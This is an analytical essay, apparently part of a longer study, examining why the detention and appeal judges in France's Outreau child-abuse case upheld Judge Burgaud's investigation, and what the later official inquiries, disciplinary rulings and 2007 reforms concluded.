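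Lacombe formally became investigating judge on 3 September 2002. The next day he refused a set of requests that defence lawyers had submitted before the inquiry closed. He made 18 of the 41 refusals in the case that month.

Delarue had asked for a complete photo album because the existing one lacked about a dozen people whom the children or adults had accused. Lacombe replied that showing the children these photographs would not help establish the truth. Delarue also wanted photographs of Marécaux from 1997 to 2000, to show what he had looked like at the time. Lacombe called that request a delaying tactic, although Marécaux was in jail and had nothing to gain from delay.

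Marécaux, a bailiff, wanted investigators to find his work diaries for 1995 and 1996. Badaoui said that he had come to her flat on business in 1998, but his practice's only file on the Delays dated from those earlier years. Lacombe reasoned that the diaries had probably been destroyed or thrown away, since investigators had not seized them, so there was no need to search. He also declined to question Franck Devulder, the French officer quoted in the Belgian police report, because it would add nothing to the work already in the file.

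Sandrine Lavier had asked for separate confrontations with her three accusers. Lacombe answered that Burgaud had already ruled on a similar request in March and that nothing had happened since to justify "new" separate confrontations, although none had ever been held.

Houillon finds it hard to believe that Lacombe could have mastered such a complex file in the time available. Lacombe told the commission that he had met Burgaud before taking over, but that they had spoken little about Outreau. His order shows that he knew the Belgian report, so he had evidently read some of the file. That makes his refusal to question Devulder harder to defend.

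### The ruling of 25 October 2002

The chamber overruled Lacombe on one point. Odile Marécaux was accused of raping one of the Delay boys in November 1998. Dr Dickès had examined that boy on 6 January 1999, during the police inquiry into the invented stranger, and had found no clinical sign of sexual abuse. In January 2002 Berton asked for the papers from that inquiry. Burgaud agreed, but the copy that arrived months later lacked the doctor's report. When Berton asked again in July, Burgaud replied that he had already granted the request. Berton tried once more in August, and Lacombe refused, saying that three other experts had since examined the boy.

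On 25 October the chamber ordered the report added. It reasoned that a medical certificate from the period of the alleged crimes could help establish the truth, though it noted that physical traces disappear quickly in a child of that age.

Houillon overstates the report's importance when he calls it decisive for Odile Marécaux. According to the medical opinion he cites, such injuries heal in less than six weeks, and six weeks before 6 January is 25 November. The examination could therefore provide little evidence of an assault earlier in November. The report was still one of the few pieces of physical evidence in the case, and getting it into the file took ten months and three requests.

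On the same day, the chamber upheld all of Lacombe's refusals of Alain Marécaux's requests. It also refused Dausque a second confrontation, reasoning that he had answered his accusers perfectly well without a lawyer and that nothing new had happened since. The one successful appeal required the judges only to add an existing document, whereas the others required work that might have produced new testimony or undermined old identifications. The request for the document was easier to grant, but one success is too few to be sure that this made the difference.

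### How a refusal limits what later judges see

A judge who reviews a refusal to gather evidence has to estimate the value of evidence that isn't in the file. Accusations and their confirmations add pages to the file, while a check that nobody carries out adds only a refusal. Lacombe and the chamber then cited the absence of anything new as a reason to refuse again, although the steps they were refusing were the most likely to produce it.

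Burgaud refused requests for the accused to face the children, citing a psychologist's opinion. He asked her whether a confrontation would be likely to increase each child's trauma, and she always answered that it would. Because the refusals rested on an expert's opinion, they were hard to challenge on appeal. Paul Bensussan, a psychiatrist, told the commission that a neutral judge would have asked whether the child's condition was compatible with a confrontation. Protecting the children was a legitimate aim, and judges often refuse such requests. But the accused and the children still met at the bitter trial in Saint-Omer.

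The investigating judge, Burgaud, also controlled the wording of the record. He noted the questions and answers and dictated them to his clerk. One of his clerks said that he usually combined two or three questions and their answers. Badaoui first named the Legrands, whom she did not know, in an interview on 27 August 2001. Her answer runs for 33 lines with no recorded interruption, yet she says that the owner "is indeed called Daniel Legrand", as if someone had just suggested the name. Burgaud denied suggesting it. An attentive reviewing judge could have noticed the odd phrase, but could not have learned from the record whether an unrecorded question had prompted it.

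Duchochois's lawyer complained about a similar gap in the minutes. She said she had heard Badaoui date the abuse to November and December 1999, after Duchochois had left Outreau, but the minutes gave only the year. Burgaud replied that nobody else had heard the remark. Houillon could not establish who was right, and an appeal judge working from the minutes could not have done so either.

Burgaud could also remove material from the case. On 19 April 2002 he split the murder inquiry from the main investigation, an administrative decision that nobody could appeal. The Belgian report stayed in the main file, but the defence lost access to the separate inquiry, where further work might have shown how readily Badaoui confirmed an invented story. At the Saint-Omer trial, lawyers who raised the murder were told that the matter was still open.

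Missing evidence explains only part of the failure, because the reviewers could have seen the contradictions over Godard, the cyst, Martel's golf competition and the Belgian report.

### The order for trial

Lesigne signed his final submission on 6 March 2003. A week later Lacombe signed a 93-page order, worded almost identically, sending the accused for trial. Lesigne had mistyped *domination* as *nomination* when describing one of the accused's "will to dominate", and the same error appears in Lacombe's order. Both documents also contain the accusation that Franck Lavier raped several children, including his own son, between September 1998 and May 2000, although the son was not born until August 2000.

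Lacombe denied copying and pasting. He told the commission that he had reproduced the prosecutor's analysis in full where he agreed with it, and that the impossible date was an error he had missed on rereading. Odile Mondineu-Hederer, who presided over the second trial, said the order matched the prosecutor's submission in 95 per cent of cases. Houillon doubts anyone could write such a document in under a week. But Lacombe had received an almost identical submission in December, so he had nearly three months to check it, which makes the surviving errors harder to excuse.

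Copying also carried weak inferences forward. In June 2001 a social worker passed on local gossip that Alain Marécaux had shaved off his beard and moustache. His barber told the police that the beard had rounded his face, but that anyone who knew him would have recognised him easily. Lesigne presented this as evidence that Marécaux had tried to change his appearance, and Lacombe repeated the passage. Lesigne later conceded that his wording had been inappropriate.

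The two men did disagree about Odile Marécaux. Lesigne wanted the charges of rape and sexual assault against her dropped, but Lacombe sent her for trial over two of the Delay boys. Lesigne appealed, but his superiors at Douai asked for her to stand trial over all four.

### The decision of 1 July 2003

The investigation chamber heard the case in public on 4 June 2003 and sent all seventeen accused for trial on 1 July. Its judges had read the file closely enough to correct some mistakes. They removed the charge concerning Lavier's unborn son. They also dropped Couvelard from the operative part of the ruling, because Lacombe had formally cleared him on grounds of mental incapacity even though nobody had ever placed him under investigation.

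These corrections concerned a date and a point of procedure. The judges did not see either problem as a reason to distrust the accusers, although the boys had accused a man who could not dress himself. They sent Odile Marécaux for trial for raping the boy whose medical report they had added to the file. They also kept the charge that Martel had raped a young girl, although she had named a taxi driver called "Marcel". The psychologist present at her interview had warned that her account deserved only "very relative" credibility.

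Éric Dupond-Moretti, one of the defence lawyers, told the commission that in borderline cases investigation chambers send people to the assize court and leave the decision to the jury. If the judges at Douai reasoned that way, they left their doubts for the jury to resolve while most of the accused spent another ten months in jail. On 15 October, the Court of Cassation dismissed the challenge to their ruling.

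The jurors at Saint-Omer never heard from Masson. Lathoud told the commission that he had given no instruction about witnesses. But in June 2004 he had written to the justice minister that the "particularly cautious and subjective" conclusions of Masson's report had led the prosecution not to call him. Mondineu-Hederer had Masson testify at the second trial, in Paris.

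## How the reviewing judges explained their decisions

In February 2006 the detention judges from Boulogne and the appeal judges from Douai explained their decisions to the parliamentary commission. They blamed the wording of the law, the lack of time, the limits of a paper file and the fact that few people argued for release. They also described how far they relied on one another's work, and seemed to regard this as ordinary practice.

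An earlier official review, by the justice ministry's working group on Outreau, took place while the six appeals were still pending. According to its report, published by Vie publique, the group decided not to hear any judge or lawyer who had taken part in the case, including the reviewing judges.

### Testimony after the acquittals

The witnesses swore to tell the truth, but judges could decline to describe their deliberations. Beauvais, the chamber's president, therefore did not have to disclose what three judges had discussed before they refused to free Martel, though he could say how many files he had to read.

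The witnesses also risked disciplinary proceedings, because the justice minister had ordered an administrative inquiry on the day of the Paris acquittals. The two detention judges, Marlière and Rubantel, each brought a lawyer, who had to stay silent. Both judges replied to complaints that the acquitted had made when they testified to the commission in January.

Judges testifying about their own decisions had good reason to stress whatever was outside their control. Their explanations may still be true, and some can be checked. Beauvais made a harmless slip when he recalled a single request for a public hearing in the case, since Houillon found two, both from Alain Marécaux. Beauvais also claimed that he had blocked only one appeal on its merits, when he had blocked three. That error is more serious because it made his own part look smaller. Several judges also made admissions that reflected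 badly on themselves, and those deserve more trust.

Besnier (2008), in *Le phénomène Outreau*, distinguishes the public speech of these hearings from the transcribed speech of the investigation. The judges' written orders belong with the investigation and date from before anyone knew the outcome, so they are a better guide than the hearings to what a judge thought at the time.

The transcripts establish what the witnesses said in 2006, but what was said in testimony at Burgaud's later disciplinary hearing is less certain. Newspapers attributed offensive remarks about local people to a judge who had presided over an investigation chamber. According to the justice minister's June 2009 reply to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 43399*, the judge denied making them and said he had only mentioned two earlier abuse cases that his chamber had handled.

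### Could a detention judge discuss the facts?

Marlière read article 145 as barring any debate on the facts, and called the hearing before the detention judge "truncated". The prosecutor could still mention the facts briefly in support of detention, so on his reading a suspect could hear the accusations repeated before a judge who was not allowed to test them.

Lesigne, the prosecutor, read the law the same way. He called the hearing extremely artificial and said it would be wrong for him to go into the substance. His agreement makes it more likely that Marlière sincerely held this view and that it was common at Boulogne, but it doesn't make the reading correct. When the commission's president, André Vallini, asked which article contained the ban, Marlière could point only to his own interpretation of article 145.

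Other detention judges read the article differently. Françoise Barbier-Chassaing, a detention judge at Créteil, near Paris, told the commission that practice varied. Houillon reports that some detention judges set out the evidence against the suspect in their orders. Some made detention conditional on particular investigative steps, because they thought only this kind of control kept a case from stalling. A judge who worked that way could have extended Wiel's detention on condition that Wiel face his accusers one at a time.

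Marlière's own order of 8 November 2002 is also hard to reconcile with his testimony. Wiel had asked for a public hearing on the extension of his detention, and Marlière refused partly because the parties' remarks would "necessarily" concern the substance of the file. If the law had barred any discussion of the substance, the children would not have needed protection from it. But Marlière expected the parties to discuss it, so he could have asked them questions about it.

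Marlière's reading of article 145 as a ban on debate also leaves most of his decisions unexplained. A detention judge ruled on release requests without a hearing, so a ban on debate was irrelevant. Marlière could weigh the facts in his office for as long as the deadline allowed, and he did so when he freed Christian Godard. His reading explains at most the silence at the hearings, not the refusals he wrote afterwards or those of the appeal judges.

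The article was still causing disputes fifteen years later. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2021-935 QPC* (2021) concerned whether a detention judge had to inform suspects of their right to remain silent. Such a warning would have little purpose if nobody could discuss the facts at the hearing.

### Late nights at Boulogne

The detention judges at Boulogne had many other duties. The Sangatte refugee camp was nearby, and Rubantel described mornings spent on the detention of foreigners, sometimes with no time for lunch. Fast-track criminal trials followed, some about mass fights in the camp. Then she dealt with release requests, and in the evening she often had new requests to jail someone.

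She recalled that at a hearing at one in the morning, the suspect was exhausted after police custody and had not eaten, the lawyer and the investigating judge were tired, and the police officers were waiting to leave. She felt that everyone wanted to get it over with. She thought the law should have let the judge postpone the decision until the next day.

Marlière said he had got home at one or two in the morning several times, with hearings on foreigners starting at nine. He added that he wasn't trying to hide behind overwork.

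These accounts are convincing for first detentions, when a judge might have to absorb months of investigation in one evening. They are less convincing for extensions, because everyone knew in advance when a period of detention would end. A ministry circular of December 2000 recommended giving the detention judge at least two weeks' notice. In Wiel's case, sixteen days passed between Lacombe's order and the hearing, and Marlière still granted the extension based on the paragraph Lacombe had copied from the prosecutor.

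The judge had three working days to decide each release request, and about seven a month arrived in this case alone. That left little time to reread thousands of pages, though a judge who handled most of the requests would have come to know the file.

Houillon also quotes the ministry's working group, which found that many judges avoided the detention judge's post and that it often went to someone new to the court who might not know criminal procedure well. Inexperience was not the problem at Boulogne, where Marlière and Rubantel had both been investigating judges and Rubantel had spent ten years in criminal work.

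### Twenty-five cases a sitting at Douai

Beauvais told the commission that he had signed more than 20,000 rulings in eight years at Douai. His chamber sat three times a week, from 9 a.m. to 2 or 3 p.m., and heard about 25 cases each time. That is 12 to 14 minutes a case, not counting deliberations.

One judge prepared each case and reported on it to the others. Beauvais said this judge had two or three days at best to read about eight files and write the reports, while also sitting in another session and finishing earlier rulings. When the Marécaux couple appealed against their first detention, the file already filled seven or eight volumes, and Beauvais had it for about 48 hours. Odile Marécaux's lawyer needed it at the same time, so the two men sat in the same office and passed the volumes back and forth.

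Beauvais compared the chamber at Douai with the one at Versailles. Viout, the senior prosecutor who had led the ministry's working group, told the commission about Lyon.

| Chamber | Judges (full-time equivalent) | Rulings a year | Rulings per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douai, during the Outreau case | 4.5 | More than 2,600 | About 580 |
| Lyon, 2005 | 3 | 1,741 | 580 |
| Versailles | 6 | About 2,000 | About 330 |

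The last column shows how many cases each judge had to prepare. Each judge also helped to decide cases that colleagues had prepared, because three judges decide each case. By the column's measure, judges at Douai were about as overloaded as those at Lyon and had some 75 per cent more cases each than those at Versailles. Detention accounted for almost three-quarters of the rulings at Douai, against 62 per cent nationally in 2004.

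Viout said the chambers were so overloaded that they could not apply the code as written and could only review each file briefly. He had no Outreau rulings to defend, so his evidence supports Beauvais's general point.

Lack of time does not explain why nearly all the rulings went the same way. A judge who had 48 hours to read eight volumes could just as well conclude that nobody had shown him enough to justify keeping a person in jail. Houillon says that detention judges who have no time to study the file grant the request as a precaution. If so, a heavy workload leads to confirmations only because judges already treat the earlier decision as the safe one.

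The chamber also had more time for its most important decision, issuing the ruling that sent all seventeen accused for trial nearly four weeks after the hearing of 4 June 2003. By then its judges had ruled on these detentions repeatedly, and Beauvais acknowledged that the chamber had already seen the file before the first Marécaux appeal.

Antoine Deguines, a defence lawyer, made the more serious allegation that the judges at Douai wrote their rulings before the hearing because they had no time afterwards. He said that when they changed their minds, the reasons sometimes did not match the result. Houillon notes that two other lawyers did not contradict him, but this is weak support because both were also defence lawyers. Beauvais described judges drafting a summary of the facts and arguments in advance, which is ordinary preparation. His account does not confirm that they also wrote the outcome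 in advance.

### Judging people from paper

Rubantel told the commission that she had never met any of the people whose release she refused. She first saw them on television, during the trial at Saint-Omer. She said the law had made the detention judge "a judge without sensations", who had only the paper file, with its consistencies and inconsistencies. She would have liked to watch some of the investigating judge's interrogations, without asking questions, to hear whether a suspect sounded indignant or sincere.

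Marlière also missed what he called the impressions of the courtroom. Odile Marécaux had complained that she kept asking for release and never saw the judge who refused. He replied that the law was the reason, not ill will or overwork. Barbier-Chassaing pointed out that the code let investigating judges, prosecutors and the president of the investigation chamber visit detainees in prison, but not the detention judge who had sent them there.

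The judges were right about the law, but it is much less clear that meeting the detainees would have changed the decisions. Wiel told Marlière in person that he was innocent, and Marlière extended his detention. Sandrine Lavier said at her first hearing that she had done nothing, and the detention judge jailed her. The appeal judges saw Mourmand at eight hearings and the younger Legrand at three, and freed neither. Martel told the commission that he had gone into his first appearance at Douai full of hope, expecting the appeal judges to see what the investigating judge had missed.

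Burgaud had spent more time with the suspects than any other judge and was convinced they were guilty. A judge who already believes the accusations can take a calm denial as coldness and an angry one as faked. Rubantel may well have been more open-minded than Burgaud, but she was describing something she wished she had been able to do, which no one can test.

Some of the best reasons for doubt were in the written file. Without meeting either man, a detention judge could read that the police had confirmed Martel's golf competition and notice that the elder Legrand's accusers had forgotten the cyst on his face. Relying on paper was a real limitation when the wording of an interview hid how Burgaud had asked his questions, but judges could still compare one interview with another.

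### "Why go further?"

Sylvie Karas, a member of the chamber, gave the clearest account of how one judge comes to follow another. She asked why she would "go further" if she had carefully read a colleague's decision, looked at the parts of the file it relied on, and agreed with the analysis.

Her method included a check of the evidence, so she was not describing blind copying. Its weakness is that the first judge chooses what the second one looks at. If the first cites three statements against a suspect, the second can confirm that all three are in the file and never see a fourth that contradicts them. A judge using this method would also have missed the flaw in Lacombe's refusal to let Sandrine Lavier face her accusers separately. The file contained Burgaud's earlier ruling, which Lacombe cited, but no record of any separate confrontation, and a judge would have had to look beyond the ruling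 to discover that.

Many detention orders offered even less to check, because they named nobody whom the detainee might threaten or contact.

Brigitte Roussel, who also served as president of the chamber at Douai, made the more damaging admission that the April 2002 ruling keeping Roselyne Godard in jail reused the reasons from an earlier ruling. One member of the chamber conceded that its stock phrase about a detainee's view of the facts was unfortunate. These statements are among the most reliable in the hearings, because they reflected poorly on the judges and anyone could check them against the rulings.

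A court may honestly repeat earlier reasons for a detention if nothing has changed. But those reasons are supposed to depend on the current danger, so a judge who reuses them has to check that the danger still exists.

Outsiders described closer ties between the judges. Pascale Pouille-Deldicque, a defence lawyer, called the detention judge a myth. She said the investigating judge telephones him, briefly summarises the file and tells him what he wants. Marlière confirmed only that investigating judges warned him when they might need him. Geneviève Giudicelli-Delage, a law professor in Paris, told the commission that judges in other countries also tend to trust those who know a file better, especially people from the same profession or with similar training. If she is right, judges may follow each other without any phone call or private understanding.

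Guy Canivet, who then headed the Court of Cassation, described a "judicial bureaucracy" in which each participant relies on the others and nobody is ultimately responsible for the decision to detain. The prosecutor asks for detention, the investigating judge passes on the request, the detention judge orders it and the chamber reviews the order.

Karas's answer partly supports his description. Her method works well if the first judge has been thorough. But Marlière believed that he could not discuss the facts with the suspect, and Beauvais said that he had far too little time to read the file. If each judge assumes that another has examined the file carefully, it may never get the examination they all rely on.

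### Who argued for release?

Beauvais complained that the prosecution had been "a little absent" at important moments. He said it had never asked the chamber to free anyone in any of the appeals over release. He wanted prosecutors to challenge the case for detention so that the judges could decide between two positions.

This argument has some merit. Prosecutors normally ask for detention, so judges might have given more weight to a prosecutor's submission in favour of release than to another plea from the defence. Lesigne later had doubts about part of the case against Odile Marécaux, but by then she was free.

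Still, the chamber did not need the prosecution's agreement to release someone. It released Odile Marécaux in June 2002 although the prosecutor general's office wanted her kept in jail. The defence also argued against the prosecution in many other appeals, including nearly all of Martel's, but the chamber refused to free him.

Marlière made a similar complaint about defence lawyers. He said he hardly ever received a written brief supporting a release request, except those for the Marécaux couple and one for Christian Godard. When he was an investigating judge, lawyers had come to ask him what it would take to get a client released, but he said none did so when he was a detention judge. In the Outreau case, for example, no lawyer came to offer him an address for a client and ask whether that would change his mind.

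His memory was less reliable about Douai. He told the commission that lawyers almost always filed briefs there, and that the law required them to. In fact the law only allowed briefs, and lawyers filed them in just over half of the detention appeals during the inquiry.

Godard's release suggests that a good brief could work. But Marlière said the Marécaux couple's lawyers almost always sent him long briefs, and neither spouse owed their release to a detention judge. Written argument may have been necessary to persuade him, but it was not enough.

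The code limited lawyers at Douai to "summary observations", and Philippe Lescène, Sandrine Lavier's lawyer, said that judges cut them off even when a person's freedom was at stake. Hubert Delarue, who represented Alain Marécaux, asked how anyone could explain in a summary remark that the courts were making a mistake. The judges regretted hearing too little opposition, while these lawyers said the judges had not wanted to listen, and both accounts may be true. Lawyers could put their full argument in a written brief, but a detainee without a brief depended on what somebody said at the hearing.

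The government's reform bill addressed part of this problem. According to the Assemblée nationale, it required suspects to have a lawyer at their detention hearing. That would have helped detainees such as Sandrine Lavier, who had no lawyer, but it would not have made a judge more willing to be persuaded.

### The defence of the institution

Not all the judges thought they had something to explain. Aude Lefebvre, a member of the Douai chamber, told the commission that the justice system "had worked well" in the case. Rubantel, who was less certain, said she had asked herself whether detention judges merely followed others. She thought they did not, partly because prosecutors and investigating judges had already filtered out the weaker requests.

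Lefebvre defended her view, which sounds extraordinary after thirteen acquittals, by saying that the chamber's opinion had never been fixed. She said its judges treated an earlier ruling as settled only if the file was still at the same stage, and even then they discussed the case again. She added that several of them looked at the file when possible.

The chamber sometimes changed course. It freed Roselyne Godard four months after refusing to, and it added the medical report that Lacombe had refused to include. Lefebvre's exception is a problem because almost nothing new entered the file after September 2002, so the file was at much the same stage for most of the detainees' time in jail. The judges may have discussed Wiel's case each time he asked for release, as she said, but their deliberations are secret, so this cannot be checked.

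Gilles Straehli, who presided over the investigation chamber at Nancy, offered a more modest defence, saying that judges like him had never understood Parliament to want them to systematically contradict the investigating judge or the detention judge. He was speaking about the role in general, and he had less reason than the Douai judges to justify what had happened in their chamber.

He was right that an appeal judge who opposed every decision would be no more use than one who approved them all, but the detainees at Douai needed only a judge who would read the evidence before deciding whether to agree with Burgaud.

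Thierry Marembert, a lawyer who also testified, thought that chambers usually looked only for obvious errors, because they felt that the investigating judge had already weighed the facts on both sides. Judges who saw their task this way could work conscientiously and still change almost none of Burgaud's conclusions. They would correct an impossible date, as the Douai chamber did in July 2003, without asking whether the mistake cast doubt on the accusers.

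## Individual fault or failure of the system: the official findings

Four official bodies examined the Outreau affair between 2004 and 2009, and they reached different conclusions partly because their aims differed. A working group at the justice ministry sought to draw lessons rather than assign blame. A parliamentary inquiry examined why the courts had failed. The ministry's judicial inspectorate looked for misconduct by individuals, as did the High Council of the Judiciary (*Conseil supérieur de la magistrature*), which disciplines French judges. The High Council reprimanded Burgaud in 2009, but none of the judges who had reviewed his work was sanctioned.

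### The working group: isolation and overload

The justice minister set up the working group on 3 July 2004, the day after the first verdict. Eight of its fourteen members were judges or prosecutors, including its chair, Jean-Olivier Viout. The group set out its findings in the Ministère de la justice's *Rapport du groupe de travail chargé de tirer les enseignements du traitement* (2005). Its members read documents from the case file and heard dozens of practitioners, but none of the judges who had reviewed the detentions. Viout and a colleague met two people from the case, the presiding judge at Saint-Omer and the defence lawyer Éric Dupond-Moretti, but mainly to explain the group's work. The group could therefore describe how French investigation chambers worked, but could not learn why the judges at Douai had ruled as they did.

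The group blamed the investigating judge's solitude and rejected the popular view that Burgaud's youth was the problem. It thought working alone left the judge with a single point of view and exposed him to outside influences such as press attention. It wanted the investigation chamber to be able to impose a second investigating judge, who would take a fresh look at the evidence for and against the suspects. The group knew this could fail, because judges in charge of shared cases sometimes gave their colleagues only minor tasks.

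Isolation explains only part of what happened at Outreau. Masson and Marlière had both warned Burgaud, but nobody with the power to stop him used it.

The group criticised the reviewers only mildly. It noted that "some" chambers exercised too little control, without naming Douai, and that many chamber presidents were too busy to monitor investigating judges properly. It said the chambers needed more staff before any other reform. It also acknowledged that judges often used detention as a "precautionary principle" when the facts were serious and the suspect contested them. Understaffing does not explain this, because a judge with half the caseload could still think that way.

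Its main proposal was an automatic hearing before the investigation chamber six months after the first detention in a case, and every six months after that for as long as anyone remained in jail. The chamber would have three months to rule. It could order the investigating judge to gather evidence, and the parties could renew requests for investigative steps that the chamber's president had not passed on to the full chamber.

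Under this proposal, hearings in the Outreau case would have been due in August 2001 and February 2002, since Badaoui and Delay went to jail on 22 February 2001. The second would have been well timed, because Legrand withdrew his murder story on 19 February 2002, the sceptical Belgian police report arrived in March, and the chamber would have had until late May to rule. But the group wanted the hearings to stop once the investigating judge gave notice that his inquiry was complete, which Burgaud did on 7 August 2002. The eight people who then waited twenty-one months for their trial would have had no automatic review.

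### The parliamentary inquiry: judicial following

Houillon's report for the parliamentary commission, published in June 2006, was harsher. It concluded that the courts had no culture of control and that judges habitually adopted the previous judge's position, a practice it called *suivisme judiciaire* (judicial following).

The two diagnoses lead to different remedies. Adding judges should produce more disagreement if reviewers approve too much because they are short of time, but not if they approve because they do not see disagreement as part of their job. The order for trial is the best evidence for the inquiry's view. The chamber had time to read the file closely and correct mistakes in it, and still sent all seventeen people for trial.

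A high confirmation rate is not enough to prove judicial following. The inquiry's case rests on signs that judges left work undone, such as the copied paragraph about Wiel or the reused reasons for detaining Roselyne Godard. These signs are good evidence about particular decisions but weaker evidence about a whole profession, since the inquiry chose to study a case that had gone wrong.

### A decision that belongs to no one

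Guy Canivet's "judicial bureaucracy" suggests why judges might follow one another without deciding to. When many people share a decision, nobody can attribute it to any one of them, so each has a sensible reason to feel less responsible. Each extra layer of review gives all the others another reason. This explanation fits the way Rubantel and Karas talked in 2006 better than overload does.

But Canivet's point goes too far as an account of who was responsible. A single detention judge signed each detention order, and Marlière signed most of them. Beauvais decided by himself to keep three appeals from reaching the bench. Only the chamber's collective rulings are anonymous, because the law keeps its deliberations secret.

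Some politicians thought that blaming the system protected the people in it. In *Question écrite n° 100299*, Raoult (2006) complained to the justice minister that the inspectorate's report gave the impression of a profession protecting itself. He added that Houillon had proposed referring the matter to the High Council. Houillon had done the most to describe the failure as collective, but he evidently did not think this excused everyone.

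The facts of the case partly support both explanations. Lacombe went on refusing the same requests as Burgaud, and different reviewers reached much the same results, which points to something the judges shared. But Roselyne Godard went free when different judges heard her appeal, and the deputy prosecutor Véronique Carré opposed jailing Duchochois, so people in the same system, with the same file and workload, could act differently.

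### The inspectorate and the two referrals

The minister had asked the inspectorate only whether the conduct of individuals might amount to a disciplinary fault, so it could find that a judge had worked badly and still answer no. According to Raoult, a critic of its report, the inspectorate found "no fault or error" on Burgaud's part. "No error" would be a surprising conclusion about this investigation, but the minister's reply did not dispute Raoult's summary.

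The justice minister nevertheless announced in July 2006 that he was referring Burgaud, the investigating judge, and Lesigne, the prosecutor, to the High Council. He made the announcement in *Question écrite n° 42896*, in reply to Remiller, a deputy who had asked two years earlier what penalties Burgaud might face. The minister referred none of the detention judges or appeal judges, and he did not explain why.

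### Why the High Council could not judge the reviewers

The High Council gave a reason that December, while Parliament was debating whether to make judges more accountable. In a statement reprinted in the Conseil supérieur de la magistrature's *Rapport d'activité 2009* (2010), it said that judicial decisions must stay outside disciplinary law. It argued that anyone who objects to a ruling should appeal, and that judges who could be punished for their rulings would be open to pressure. Judges who ruled as a panel could not be punished, it added, because nobody could release them from their oath to keep deliberations secret. It allowed one exception, for a judge who exceeded the limits of a case so grossly and systematically that the result was no longer a judicial act.

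The Conseil constitutionnel, in its commentary on the 2007 reform of judicial discipline, traces this position to a High Council decision of February 1981.

The rule has a good purpose, because judges who feared punishment for bad decisions on detention would probably jail more people. The authorities would be most likely to punish a judge who had freed someone who then committed a crime, since that mistake makes the news at once, while an innocent person in jail attracts much less attention.

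The council relied on appeals to correct bad decisions, but at Outreau many of the bad decisions were themselves rulings on appeal. The only court above the chamber was the Court of Cassation, which does not weigh evidence. A detainee whom three judges had wrongly refused to release could neither get a higher court to examine the facts nor, under the rule, have the judges called to account.

An investigating judge is more exposed to discipline than a judge who only makes rulings. He also questions witnesses, orders expert reports and keeps the record, and the council could assess how carefully he did these things.

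### The reprimand of April 2009

On 24 April 2009 the High Council gave Burgaud, by then a prosecutor, a reprimand to be entered on his file. AFP's *French judge rapped over child sex trial fiasco* (2009) called it the lightest possible sanction and reported accusations that he had been "let off lightly". The deputy Rudy Salles told the Assemblée nationale that the public had not understood the sanction.

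The Conseil supérieur de la magistrature said that a disciplinary court should not assess an investigating judge's intellectual approach to a case in hindsight. It could punish professional failings that showed too little activity, or a marked lack of rigour likely to harm the inquiry. The council found that Burgaud's lapses, which it described as poor command of the case, negligence and clumsiness, were not disciplinary offences individually but together amounted to a marked lack of rigour. It cleared him of bias, disloyalty and disrespect for human dignity.

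The reprimand is therefore a poor measure of how badly the investigation went. Burgaud's central mistake was to believe Badaoui, which was part of the intellectual approach that the council would not judge. The council also had to leave out conduct covered by an August 2002 law, which granted an amnesty for most disciplinary faults committed before 17 May of that year. By that date, Burgaud had done all but the last twelve weeks of his work.

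In its published summary of the decision, the High Council does not mention the approvals that Burgaud had received from the detention judges and the chamber, or suggest that it treated them as an excuse. But the summary does show how approval can protect an investigator indirectly. In March 2007 the Conseil constitutionnel had struck down a new disciplinary offence, the serious and deliberate breach of a procedural rule that protects the parties, because the text did not require a court to have first established the breach in a final ruling. When the High Council judged Burgaud, it cited such a ruling as an indispensable condition for disciplinary proceedings.

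Such rulings come largely from the reviewing courts. A chamber that lets a breach pass fails the detainee and leaves the disciplinary body without the finding it needs. Burgaud was still reprimanded for lack of rigour, which required no earlier ruling, but the chamber's approval may have limited what else he could be disciplined for.

The council's reasoning about accumulation also helps to explain why only one judge was disciplined. Many small lapses could add up against Burgaud because they were all his, whereas a judge who sat on only two or three of the Douai appeals had few lapses to count. This does not explain why Marlière and Beauvais were not disciplined, since each took dozens of decisions in the case. The rule about judicial decisions protected them.

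So many magistrates had handled the Outreau case during the original proceedings that one of them also sat on the council that reprimanded Burgaud. His lawyer discovered this after the reprimand, and it came up in evidence to the Assemblée nationale on the council's ethical rules. Nobody challenged the decision before the Conseil d'État, which could have reviewed it.

The law of 5 March 2007 toughened judicial discipline but came too late to apply to the Outreau magistrates, as the justice minister explained in January 2010 in a reply to Hunault (*Question écrite n° 48840*). It allowed the council to ban a judge from sitting alone for up to five years, and the council used this penalty twice in 2009. The idea is that colleagues will restrain a weak judge. The Outreau case offers little support for this, because the three judges who sat together at Douai failed to check the investigating judge.

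### What Parliament changed

A second law, passed the same day in March 2007, dealt with criminal procedure. The table lists the main changes to the review process, along with two later ones.

| Measure | What became of it | Bearing on Outreau |
|---|---|---|
| The judge must arrange a lawyer for a suspect who has none at the first detention hearing | In force since 2007 | Sandrine Lavier had no lawyer in May 2001 |
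| Detention hearings for adults are public unless a party objects on listed grounds | In force since 2007 | The grounds include harm to other people, so Marlière could still have closed Wiel's hearing to protect the children |
| Judges may not refuse a separate confrontation merely because a group one is arranged | In force since 2007 | Burgaud and Lacombe never granted one |
| The chamber may examine a whole case while a suspect is in detention | In force since 2007, at the discretion of the chamber's president | Beauvais would have decided whether to hold it |
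| Panels of three investigating judges | Due in 2010, postponed several times, repealed in 2016 | Three judges would have shared Burgaud's main decisions |
| The president of the Republic appoints detention judges to the post by decree | In force since 2017 | Marlière and Rubantel owed the role to the head of their court |

The rules on lawyers and public hearings changed how hearings are conducted, but not how detention judges decide release requests, the most common kind of decision in the Outreau case. The judge still rules on these from the written file, without a hearing.

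The chamber's new examination came closest to what Viout's group had wanted, and it becomes possible after three months of detention, sooner than the group had proposed. The chamber can order a release, cancel flawed steps or take the case away from the investigating judge. The group wanted the hearing to be automatic, but Parliament left the decision to the chamber's president, whose refusal nobody can challenge. A president who already thinks an investigation is going well has no reason to call the hearing, so the safeguard depends on the president already having the doubts that the hearing was meant to raise. The law also kept the group's cut-off, so the president can no longer call a hearing once the investigating judge gives notice that the inquiry is complete.

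The three-judge panels were the most ambitious reform, but they never sat. They needed more judges than many courts had. Viout's group had already worried about courts with only one or two investigating judges, and had called collective decisions on detention almost impossible to organise. The government also lost interest in the office of investigating judge, which the panels were meant to improve. On 6 March 2009, the justice minister told the Assemblée nationale, a committee chaired by Philippe Léger proposed putting prosecutors in charge of all criminal inquiries and turning the investigating judge into a "judge of inquiry and freedoms", who would supervise investigations instead of running them. Parliament never adopted that plan, and it finally repealed the panels.

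Nobody can say whether three investigating judges working together would have helped. Three judges who question the same witnesses are more likely to notice a leading question than three who read the minutes afterwards. But they might instead have divided the work and trusted one another, as Viout's group had already seen when several investigating judges shared a case.

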